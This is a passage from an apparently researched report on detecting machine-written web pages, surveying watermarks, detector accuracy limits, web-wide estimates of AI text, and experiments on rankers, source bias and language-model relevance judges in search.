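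Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. Few outsiders can check for either. Anthropic limits text detection to a private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). Google opened a SynthID detector to the public in October, but *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* (Southern, 2026) lists only images, video and audio among the things the detector checks. If a text detector were open to everyone, a spammer could revise a page until the mark disappeared, just as leaked spam scores would help a spammer get past Google's filters. Google can presumably look for Gemini's mark in its own index, but it would need other developers' help to find their marks, and a spammer can choose a model that has no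 watermark.

### A limit on every detector

Without a watermark, a detector can only use the natural differences between human and machine writing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can do:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. TV (the total variation distance) measures how much machine and human writing differ. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine produces a text in the set and the probability that a person does. It is 0 if the machine and the person produce every text with the same probability,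 and 1 if they never produce the same text.

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The proof starts from the fact that the texts a detector flags form a set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 21% of machine-written texts. Averaging this maximum detection rate over all false positive rates gives the formula.

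Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, and found that it did in an artificial language and, by a rough estimate, in the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. But GPT-2 only imitated its training text. Developers now train models further to act as assistants, which seems to give them a recognisable style. By the same inequality, if a detector catches 99% of machine-written texts with a 1% false positive rate, TV is at least about 0.98 for texts like those in the test. Where current detectors do that well, the limit is not yet a practical obstacle. It could become one if spammers made their models write more like people.

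### Many pages from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to judge. If it receives *n* texts that all come from the same source, the distance between a human collection and a machine one is roughly

TV(*n*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*n*C)

for large *n*. The constant C is above zero whenever the two sources differ at all, so with enough texts the distance approaches 1 and detection becomes almost certain. The number of texts required grows with 1/TV², which means that halving the distance for a single text quadruples it. In one of the experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages together.

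The detector that catches 21% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would flag about 21 pages on a site with 100 machine-written pages, and about one on a site with 100 human-written pages. A search engine that acted only on sites with at least eight flagged pages would hardly ever make a mistake.

This calculation assumes that the pages are independent draws from one source, as Chakraborty and colleagues do in their main result. Pages on a real site often share a prompt, a template and a subject, so a detector may make the same mistake on all of them. In the extreme case, it flags either all 100 pages or none, and the site provides no more evidence than a single page. A second theorem in their paper allows for dependence within groups of texts and requires more samples as the dependence grows. A detector can also repeat its mistakes on an honest owner's site, because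 someone who writes like a language model does so on every page. The researchers He and Govindan also judge whole sites instead of single pages.

### Tests of commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors advertise near-perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists their claims, including 99.98% for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero.

Tests by other researchers partly support these figures. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite, tested both detectors on 200 human texts and on new texts from three recent models, and neither detector made a mistake. But a detector with a false positive rate of 1.5%, which is far too high for a search engine, would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 200 human texts. The human texts also came from RAID, a public benchmark that the companies could have used to improve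 their detectors.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before the release of ChatGPT, so practically every flag was a mistake. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but they also have a label for mixed authorship. When the researchers counted that label as a flag, Pangram made far more mistakes and GPTZero somewhat more. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when they also accepted its less confident verdicts. A search engine that wanted to catch partly machine-written pages would have to accept these extra errors.

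*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors by their accuracy at fixed thresholds. Pangram came first with a score of 0.982, followed by GPTZero with 0.909. Originality.ai tied for third with 0.897 and was biased towards calling human text machine-written. This bias is another reason to be cautious about Originality.ai's own study of the sites Google removed in March 2024.

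Good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first 500 as human and 10 of the second 500 as AI. Without knowing whether people or AI wrote the articles, one can't say whether GPTZero missed 108 AI articles or Pangram mislabelled some human ones. The study is not fully independent, since two of its authors, Emi and Spero, also wrote the paper that describes Pangram.

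Detectors are less reliable on human text that AI has lightly edited. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai was 96% accurate on Arabic articles, with a false positive rate of 8%. But it flagged 88% of human articles as AI-written after a Mistral or Gemma model had slightly polished them. The study of peer reviews concludes that a rule allowing reviewers to polish their reviews with AI is currently unenforceable.

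### SlopShape: wording and structure

*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) tested detectors on company blog posts, which resemble search spam more closely than essays do. Madler collected 2,250 posts written by people at 268 companies, all archived before ChatGPT. A language model summarised each post as a brief, and five recent models each wrote a new post from every brief, producing 11,250 AI posts. The test posts came from companies absent from the training data.

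The study measures success by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets caught. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for human and AI posts, and 100 is perfect. ModernBERT, a small language model that Madler trained to classify the posts by their text, scored 100.0. A reduced version of Binoculars scored 78.2. The study's design may partly explain the perfect score, because the human posts date from 2008 to 2022 and the AI posts from August 2026. Madler also acknowledges that formatting partly explains another word-based classifier's perfect result.

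Madler argued from earlier studies that rewording defeats detectors like ModernBERT, but did not test ModernBERT on reworded posts. In one of those studies, Sadasivan and colleagues had a language model paraphrase passages repeatedly. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7% for a watermark detector and from 100% to 60% for a classifier trained by OpenAI. These were early detectors, and newer ones may perform better.

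As an alternative, Madler proposed detecting AI posts by their structure. A language model answers 176 multiple-choice questions about each post, such as whether it states its thesis before the first section and what kind of evidence it gives. Decision trees learn which answers indicate AI. The typical AI post announces its plan, contrasts a modern approach with an outdated one, and ends by restating its thesis. The classifier scored 97.0. After each model had reworded its own posts, it scored 96.1 and misclassified 18 of the 1,450 AI posts in the test as human, up from nine.

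This is weaker evidence for structure than it seems. Madler also trained a classifier on 27 questions about style. Rewording should have disrupted it, yet its score fell only from 88.1 to 87.1, so the rewording may have been too mild to defeat a word-based detector either. It left every claim intact in 98% of the posts, and Madler did not try the commercial "humanizer" tools that people use to disguise AI text. No one asked the models to change the structure. Madler has published the questions, so a spammer could tell a model to leave out the plan and the closing summary.

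The score of 97.0 also hides a high false positive rate. The structural classifier made 29 errors on the test posts: it missed nine AI posts and wrongly flagged 20 of the 290 human posts, or 6.9%. If 5% of pages were machine-written, as in the earlier example, 57% of its flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold would probably help, since the classifier ranked the posts almost perfectly.

Another obstacle is that the method needs 11 calls to a language model for each post, while a spammer can write the post with one. Search engines could therefore run it only on pages that tests needing less computation had already flagged as suspicious. Madler, who runs a company that sells a GEO product, has released the code so that others can check the results.

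### GEO-Flag: pages written for AI answers

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether someone had rewritten a page so that AI answers would cite it, rather than who or what had written it. Their collection has 3,200 texts on 400 queries about health, finance, technology and travel. The 1,200 ordinary texts are human-written pages from before October 2022, the same pages polished by a model, and new AI-written articles based on summaries of those pages. The team produced the other 2,000 using eight families of optimisation methods, such as adding statistics, quotations or claims of authority.

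Pangram's high F1 on this task, 87.6, came largely from recognising AI writing. The paper's figures imply that it flagged about 81% of the ordinary AI-written articles, which a model had written in full, and only 4% of the human-written and polished ones. Missing almost a fifth of the fully AI-written articles is hard to reconcile with its perfect score in *Synthetic Sources?*.

To separate optimisation from authorship, Chu and colleagues trained ModernBERT on pairs of texts. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, they added one for each kind of pair, where *z* is the score the detector gives a text:

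- optimised text and its original: max(0, 2 − *z*(optimised) + *z*(original))
- polished text and its original: |*z*(polished) − *z*(original)|

In training, the detector avoids both penalties if optimising a text raises its score by at least 2 and polishing it leaves the score unchanged. This training raised F1 from 86.2 to 94.4. In a separate test on 562 texts, the detector caught 250 of the 281 optimised texts and wrongly flagged three of the other 281.

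But the ordinary texts in that separate test all came from before October 2022, so they probably included almost no AI writing. In the main test, the detector wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary AI-written articles and 1% of the other ordinary texts. The higher error rate on AI-written articles makes the study's estimate for the live web less certain. The detector flagged 898 (8.9%) of 10,095 pages from Google's results and the sources of Gemini's answers. If a quarter of the ordinary pages were AI-written, about 330 of those flags would be mistakes at those error rates.

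The same weakness could explain part of an apparent rise in optimisation. The detector flagged 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% of those modified in 2026, but the newer pages are also more likely to be AI-written. Only a fifth of the pages had a usable modification date. Chu and colleagues present these figures as estimates and advise against removing pages automatically, because optimisation is not harmful in itself.

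### Machine origin and worthless pages

Google's rule concerns a page's purpose and value, so even a detector that was never wrong about who wrote a page would be a poor way to enforce it. The detector would flag the walking association's useful pages and miss human-written content farms like those Panda targeted. A watermark has the same limitation, and according to Anthropic, it also can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

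Machine origin can still help a search engine decide which sites to examine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sites are abusive, and that models write 90% of the abusive sites but only 30% of the acceptable ones. A perfect detector of machine writing would flag 90 abusive sites and 270 acceptable ones. A flagged site would have a 25% chance of being abusive, compared with 10% for a site chosen at random. That could justify examining the site more closely, but not penalizing it. If honest publishers used models more, so that 60% of the acceptable sites were machine-written, the chance would fall to 14%, even though the detector was just as accurate.

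## Surveys of machine-written sites on the web and in search results

Researchers and marketing companies have run AI-text detectors over large samples of the web to estimate how much of it language models wrote. Their figures for 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 74%. The surveys differ in whether they count all pages or only new ones, and in how much AI text a page must contain to be counted. Estimates for search results are lower, mostly under 20%.

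### How DeGenTWeb classifies a site

*DeGenTWeb*, by He and Govindan, uses Binoculars, the detector that compares two models' predictions. The system extracts the main text of a site's pages and discards pages that are not in English, have fewer than 200 tokens, consist mostly of lists or repetition, or share more than half their text with other pages on the site. It scores 15 of the remaining pages and summarizes the spread of the scores with nine percentiles (the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th). A linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, labels the site machine-written if a weighted sum of the nine percentiles passes a cutoff.

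The researchers tested the system 30 times, each time training it on a random half of their sites and testing it on the rest. In nine out of ten trials, it wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed at most 1.5% of the machine-written ones. Of the sites the researchers made with commercial website builders, it missed 2.2% for Wix and 2.6% for B12. When it had only one page per site, it missed 15.2%. Most of the improvement from adding pages came with the first five, as the theory of pooling samples would suggest.

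Choosing the right pages mattered almost as much as scoring many of them. With 15 English pages of any kind, the system missed 13.7% of machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the others. Some mistakes remained after filtering, including a flagged site that hosted the Bible. The Bible appears so often in the training data of language models that every next word is predictable to them.

The filters also limit which sites the survey covers. He and Govindan started with almost 1.3 million sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and could classify 117,069 of them, about one in eleven. Their results therefore apply to English-language sites with a fair amount of prose, not to sites such as a shop with one-line product descriptions.

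### A rise and then a dip

Of the classified sites, 8,526 (7.3%) were labeled machine-written. At a false positive rate of 0.12%, about 130 of those would be mistakes. The machine-written share rose from 2.0% of sites that first appeared in late 2022 to 25.0% of those from early 2025, then dipped, and was 20.9% for those from early 2026.

He and Govindan dated each site by the oldest archived copy among its sampled pages, which is only a rough guide to its age. The early 2026 group has only 2,839 sites, but sampling error would shift its figure by only about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, so the fall from 25% is probably not due to chance.

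The count also misses many older sites that started using a language model, because DeGenTWeb looks for sites where nearly all the text is machine-written. To find these older sites, the researchers examined 34,172 sites with at least four pages from before ChatGPT's release and at least four from after it. On 14% of them, at least three-quarters of the newer pages looked more machine-like than three-quarters of the older ones. When they shuffled the pages' dates at random, only about 1% of the sites met that test.

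### A detector that newer models evade

The dip may show the detector failing rather than publishers losing interest in AI. In September 2026, Wix overhauled its website builder. He and Govindan made 67 new sites with it, and DeGenTWeb recognised none of them as machine-written. They then generated seven sites with each of nine models from 2026. DeGenTWeb missed all the sites from Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), and most of those from Claude Sonnet 5.5. It still caught most sites from MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

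If a third of the machine-written sites from early 2026 came from models that Binoculars can't detect, the true share would be about 31% and there would be no dip in that period. He and Govindan therefore treat all their figures as lower bounds. Their explanation fits the 2026 figure better than it fits the start of the dip in the second half of 2025, before most of these models existed.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) had even less success with Binoculars in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that its detection rate on single web pages was within about six percentage points of its false positive rate, so a flag was almost no evidence that a page was machine-written. DeGenTWeb's filtering and pooling should improve on that, though pooling 15 pages doesn't help if all 15 pass as human-written.

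Pangram, the commercial detector, did recognise the new Wix sites. In He and Govindan's test of 660 blog posts from these sites and 660 human-written pages from 2014, Pangram classified all 1,320 correctly. Binoculars would have misclassified at least 37.5% of them at any single cutoff score. The Pangram test cost about $100, and the researchers estimate that classifying 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars.

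At that price, checking a page costs nearly eight cents, about four times what the researchers paid to have a model write one. Automated oversight can't work if checking costs that much more than writing. But Pangram's price is not the same as the cost of the computing, and a search engine with its own classifier would probably pay far less than Pangram's customers do. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram, a smaller version that anyone can run, was about three times as fast as Binoculars.

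### Why other surveys give other figures

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), used Open Pangram to look for AI writing in 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. But the crawl includes many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Among pages with a publication date after its release, the share was 35%. Pew found dates on only 10% to 15% of pages, however, and those pages may not be typical of the rest.

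Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive instead. The share they classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted had reached roughly 35% by mid-2025. The match with Pew's figure is partly a coincidence, because the studies cover different dates and Pew counts pages rather than sites.

The highest figure comes from Ahrefs. In *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, Law (2025) reports that 74.2% of new pages in April 2025 contained some AI text, according to Ahrefs' own detector. Most were a mixture, and only 2.5% were entirely AI. Between 14% and 18% of all the pages were more than 70% AI, depending on how one reads the article's breakdown. Law gives no error rates for the detector, which matter a great deal when any trace of AI counts. If a detector judged a page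 in 20 separate passages and wrongly flagged 5% of human passages, it would find "some AI" on 64% of pages written entirely by people.

The marketing agency Graphite averaged the results from three AI detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) on 55,400 English articles for its study *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. It counted an article as machine-written only if it was mostly AI-generated. The machine-written share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Each detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT. Axios covered the study in May 2026 in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*.

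| Survey | What it counted | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Govindan | English sites that first appeared in early 2026, mostly AI | Binoculars, 15 pages per site | 20.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026, written or substantially edited by AI | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages, August 2026, with AI-written or AI-edited text | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% |
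| Dolezal and colleagues | Sites published by mid-2025, AI-written or AI-assisted | Pangram | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026, mostly AI | Average of three | 50% |
| Law | English pages new in April 2025, any AI text | Ahrefs' own | 74% |

The most puzzling difference is between Pew and Visokay and colleagues, who used the same archive and detector a month apart. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 32.8% of pages entirely in English were machine-written, more than three times Pew's 10%. They corrected their estimate for the detector's mistakes, including the machine-written pages it misses, while Pew reported the share of pages flagged. This correction explains only part of the difference. If Open Pangram catches 72% of machine-written pages, roughly its score on general English benchmarks, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, Pew's 10% would rise to about 13%.

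The rest of the difference probably comes from how each team set the detector's cutoff and prepared the text. On English pages from before ChatGPT, Pew's version flagged about 1% as AI-written, while the version Visokay and colleagues used flagged 4.5%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Determining which estimate is more accurate would require testing both methods on the same pages.

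The surveys also differ on the trend. Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. This is hard to reconcile with Graphite's plateau. If half of all new pages had been machine-written since early 2025, and the older pages had not changed, growth in the overall share should have slowed as it approached 50%. Both findings could still be right, because Graphite looked only at articles. Shops and local businesses may have adopted AI later than blogs, and some owners have rewritten their old pages.

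Graphite suggests that the share of AI articles stopped growing because publishers found that they do badly in search, but its data don't test this explanation. The share could also appear to level off if newer models evade the detectors. That seems less likely here than with DeGenTWeb, since each of Graphite's three detectors missed less than 5% of the test articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

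Machine-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank and estimated that 27.5% of pages in the lowest group, which contains 90% of all domains, had AI text in August 2026. In the highest group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, the share was 11.6%. It also ranged from about 6% on .edu and .gov domains to almost 30% on .com. A search engine that weighs links will therefore tend to rank machine-written pages lower, even if it doesn't try to detect them.

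### Machine-written pages in search results

In 2025, He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries taken from the titles of wikiHow articles. DeGenTWeb could classify 18,169 of the sites in the top 20 results, and 13.6% of them were machine-written. At least one machine-written site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries. The machine-written sites appeared about six times each on average, so they made up roughly 15,000 of the 200,000 results, or between one and two per search.

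Bing ranked machine-written sites almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 against 11. He and Govindan conclude that Bing doesn't seem to demote machine-written sites much. But the comparison includes only sites that reached the top 20. If Bing had pushed a thousand machine-written sites down to the fifth page of results, they wouldn't have been counted, and the medians would be the same.

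In *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 queries in June 2025. It classified 14% of the articles as mostly AI-generated, but only 7% of those in first place. It used another company's detector, Surfer, which had wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles in an earlier test. If that rate applies here, the true figures are closer to 10% and 3%, and the relative difference between first place and the results overall is larger than it appears.

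A year later, Ahrefs took a million pages from Google's top ten results and tested the roughly 150,000 that were in its database and long enough. Law (2026), in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, reports that at least 80% of the text was AI-generated on 8.4% of the pages in first place, rising to 11.7% in tenth place. Graphite counts a page as AI-generated if more than half its text is. By that definition, the figure for first place would be about 16.5%, more than double what Graphite found. Machine-written pages may have become more common in that year, or the two detectors may classify text differently.

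Graphite contrasts the machine-written share of articles in search results, 14%, with the share among new articles, roughly 50%. The gap is much weaker evidence of filtering than it seems, because search results include old pages. If 70% of the articles that rank well dated from before ChatGPT, and half of the newer ones were machine-written, then 15% of the results would be machine-written even if Google treated every article alike.

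Ahrefs also found that Google had indexed 49% of pages with little AI text and 40% of those that were at least 80% AI. Pages with little or moderate AI text appeared in results two to three times as often as pages with more. Law sees no sign that Google automatically blocks AI text, and thinks such text is usually worse. Lower quality could explain these differences, but machine-written pages also tend to be on newer sites with fewer links, which could have the same effect.

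Law found no sudden collapse in the visibility of heavily AI-written pages between June 2025 and June 2026. This part of the study used only pages that were still online, so it would have missed any site whose owner deleted it after a penalty. The finding doesn't contradict the cases of sites that fell in the August 2026 spam update, because average visibility across thousands of pages can stay level while some sites lose all of theirs.

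Neither survey shows whether Google's enforcement reduced the share of machine-written pages. Graphite's earlier survey found a share of 12% in May 2024, but it used a different detector, and both Graphite surveys came after Google's new policies of March 2024.

### Search quality before and after updates

The best-known study of search quality over time, by Bevendorff and colleagues, followed product-review searches for a year. It found that higher-ranked pages were on average more optimised, carried more affiliate links and showed signs of lower text quality, but it did not look for machine-written text. Spam sites repeatedly rose in the results, disappeared and came back. According to Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*, the researchers concluded that ranking updates, especially Google's, had "a temporary positive effect". This pattern resembles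 that of the simulated email filter whose performance swung between two levels as spammers responded to each change.

The study's results were mixed, though many headlines reported that Google was getting worse. It found somewhat less affiliate spam on Google at the end of the year than at the start, as Search Engine Roundtable pointed out, but text quality declined on all three search engines. The study covered only product reviews, and it appeared in January 2024, so it could not measure the effects of the policies Google introduced that March.

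There is little later evidence. *The enshittification of online search?*, a technical report from December 2025, reports that hardly any research has examined search quality, especially over time, and its comparison of search engines covers only coding advice. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) tracked the average quality of the domains in Google's results through three core updates and two spam updates. It found small improvements and concluded that the updates had no large effect on the average, though they could have mattered for particular kinds of search.

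Surveys of machine-written sites in search results may become harder to carry out. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that Google has shown altered results to suspected rank-tracking tools since September 2026, replacing some of the tracked sites with social media and forums. One tracking company found this on 8% of its result pages, and Ahrefs estimated 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. A survey that relied on altered results could undercount machine-written sites by missing some that Google still shows to the public.

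### Machine-written sites and abusive ones

These surveys can estimate how common machine-written text is and where it ranks, but not how much of it breaks Google's rules or harms readers, because the detectors don't assess a page's purpose or accuracy. Dolezal and colleagues looked for effects on the web as a whole and found less variety of meaning and a more positive tone as AI text increased, but no statistically significant evidence that factual accuracy declined. AI text could still be less accurate than human text, since a test can miss a real difference and an average can hide bad advice on the subjects where it does the most damage.

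He and Govindan examined how sites earn money, which gives some evidence of their purpose. In their Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 59.9% of the others. But many of the machine-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, that used a model to write about their services. There was almost no difference among the sites in Bing's results, perhaps because monetised sites of both kinds rank well for how-to questions.

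About two-thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results had addresses that were in the Internet Archive before 2023. A third of those addresses had been unused, or had no archived pages between 2020 and 2022, compared with about 6% for the other sites. One had belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic blog posts on topics from the weather to tattoos. Google's rule on expired domains is meant to cover cases like these. The other two-thirds of the older addresses had generally stayed active and begun publishing machine-written text, often much faster than before, which does not necessarily break any rule.

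Shared ownership is another clue. Among sites that carried Google adverts, 17.3% of the machine-written ones shared an advertising account with another site in the sample, about twice the rate for the other sites. The true rate of shared ownership is probably higher, because an owner can open several accounts. Sharing an account is legal and common among publishers. Of the 85 groups of sites that He and Govindan linked through advertising accounts or affiliate tags, 24 also included sites that were not machine-written.

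The researchers also looked for sites built with identical software. One group was 32 machine-written blogs on subjects such as science, jewellery and lifestyle. All 32 linked to sites that pay SAPE, a Russian network, for links to raise their search rankings. None carried adverts or affiliate links, so each might have passed for a hobby. One of them, about gemstones, also appears in the paper's list of niche sites with no clear source of income.

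## Experiments with rankers and AI answers exposed to machine-written pages

Surveys count the machine-written pages that reach search results, but they can't show whether being machine-written helped those pages get there. To test this, researchers add machine-written pages to a small collection they have built and record which pages a ranking system selects. These experiments can show what causes a ranker's choices, but only for the mix of pages the researchers chose. Other researchers simulate publishers who keep rewriting their pages to rank higher, which shows how that incentive would change the pages if the simulation's assumptions hold. Journalists and consultants have also published invented claims on the live web to see whether AI answers repeat them. These tests can prove that a real product fails, but they don't measure how often it does.

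### Retrieval collapse

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries with human-checked answers, and downloaded ten pages from Google's results for each. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small language model, write 20 new pages per question, each by merging a random selection of the ten originals. They prompted it to act as an SEO specialist and to use distinctive keywords from the originals. Google's examples of scaled content abuse include pages made in a similar way.

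The researchers added the new pages one at a time, so the machine-written share of each question's pool rose from zero to two-thirds. A ranker picked the ten best pages, and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them and cited its sources. One ranker was BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by how often the query's words appear in it, giving rare words more weight. The other was GPT-5-nano. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared the answers with those in MS MARCO.

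| Machine-written share of the pool | Share of BM25's top ten | Share of GPT-5-nano's top ten | Correct answers with BM25 | Correct answers with GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

In the last row, a ranker that chose at random would have given machine-written pages 67% of the places, so 80% is only 13 percentage points above chance. The preference is clearest when the pool is evenly split. In that case, GPT-5-nano gave machine-written pages 76% of the places, so each one was about three times as likely as an original to reach the top ten.

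Answer accuracy hardly changed, and with 1,000 questions, differences of two or three percentage points could be due to chance. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed that, by the end, about eight of the top ten pages were machine-written and drew on the same ten originals. If those eight pages agree, they may be repeating one original, including any mistake in it. Yu and colleagues call this retrieval collapse. They measured the machine-written share of the results but not the variety of facts or viewpoints, so the loss of diversity is a reasonable inference.

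GPT-5-mini also judged 67% of the new pages correct, compared with 52% of the originals, which is a good reason to rank the new pages higher. The difference is probably because a page merged from several others is more likely to contain the answer. Both rankers used only the text of the pages, and a search engine that also weighs links might have ranked the same pages much lower.

A second test added misleading pages. GPT-5-nano wrote engaging drafts without seeing the originals, then replaced facts with plausible but wrong ones. These pages filled up to 24% of the top ten places when BM25 ranked the results, and less than 0.1% when GPT-5-nano did. The answering model hardly ever cited them, but accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, perhaps because they had displaced useful pages.

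The ranker probably excluded the misleading pool for something other than falsehood, such as a clickbait style or a poorer match to the question. GPT-5-mini judged 38% of that pool correct, and the ranker excluded those pages almost as thoroughly as the false ones, so the result does not show that a language model can recognise false pages. A spammer who changed a few facts in the well-made merged pages might have got past the ranker, but the study did not test this.

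### Source bias

Many search systems use dense retrievers, neural networks that turn a query and every page into lists of numbers and select the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, then put each original and its rewrite into one collection. They reported that the retrievers tended to rank the rewrite higher, even when its meaning was the same. They named this "source bias" and warned that human writing could gradually become harder to find.

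The usual measure of source bias is

Δ = 100% × (H − L) / [(H + L)/2]

H is a ranking's score when only the human-written versions count as relevant, and L is its score when only the machine-written versions do. A negative Δ means the retriever favours machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl (2026) re-ran three of the original retrievers in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* and found a negative Δ for the top result every time, from −7% to −47%.

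But all three retrievers had been trained on MS MARCO, so Xion and Nejdl also tested retrievers before this training. A retriever called Contriever initially favoured human text, by 20% on the abstracts and 18% on the Wikipedia passages. After training on MS MARCO, it favoured machine text by 26% and 23%. Another, E5, favoured machine text on the abstracts both before and after the training, but switched from human to machine text on the Wikipedia passages. Source bias therefore seems to come from the training data rather than from dense retrieval itself.

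Researchers still disagree about why neural retrievers prefer machine-written text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the preference to low perplexity, the predictability that statistical detectors look for, which retrievers may use as a signal of relevance. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity relative to each retriever and found that it predicted relevance little better than chance, which weakens this explanation. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that passages labelled relevant in the training data share surface features with machine-written text, and that retrievers learn to use those features as a shortcut for judging relevance.

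Other studies did not find the bias. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, used a Gemini model to rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs. Scores from a ranker based on a language model barely changed, and the few that did rose as often as they fell. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that word-matching rankers favour human-written documents when a person wrote the query and machine-written ones when a language model rephrased it. This could matter for AI answers, because the model behind them often writes its own search queries.

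*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that some language models favoured sources labelled as written by a person over sources labelled as written by an AI. A spammer could exploit this with a false byline.

Source bias can't fully explain the results of Yu and colleagues, because BM25, which has no neural network, also favoured the merged pages. Those pages differed from the originals in content as well as wording. A search engine can test its own retrievers for source bias by comparing how they rank original pages and machine-rewritten copies, then retrain any that show it. Outsiders can't run this test on Google's retrievers, so they don't know whether those retrievers have the bias.

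### Language models as relevance judges

Search companies have begun to use language models for work that human raters used to do. Microsoft's Bing has reportedly had them label results for relevance since late 2022, alongside human experts, and it regularly checks their labels against those of trained people. Model labels cost much less, so a company can collect far more. But the writer, the ranker and the judge may then all be language models with the same preferences.

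Balog and colleagues tested what happens when the ranker and the judge are both language models. For each of 97 queries, they compared language-model rankings of 100 candidate passages with an ideal ranking, made by sorting the same passages by human relevance labels. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant passages near the top. On the 43 queries from 2019, the ideal ranking scored 0.892 under the human labels and the best language-model ranker scored 0.747. The order reversed when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, with the ideal ranking scoring 0.864 and the language-model ranker 0.947.

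The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model judge. The ideal ranking was derived from the human labels, so it was bound to come first when scored against them. A new panel of people would probably have disagreed with some of the labels too. The experiment is good evidence that models agree with each other more than with these particular people, but it can't separate errors that the models share from errors in the labels.

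*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) gives more direct evidence of favouritism. The researchers used re-rankers, the slower models that reorder a first selection of results, as judges. Each gave its own rankings the highest scores, followed by those of models from the same family. People can also exploit this kind of evaluation. Balog and colleagues recount that one team deliberately built its entry for a 2024 research competition to suit the automatic judge. The entry came fifth under that judge but 28th under human assessment. *Judging the Judges* (2025) calls this danger circular evaluation.

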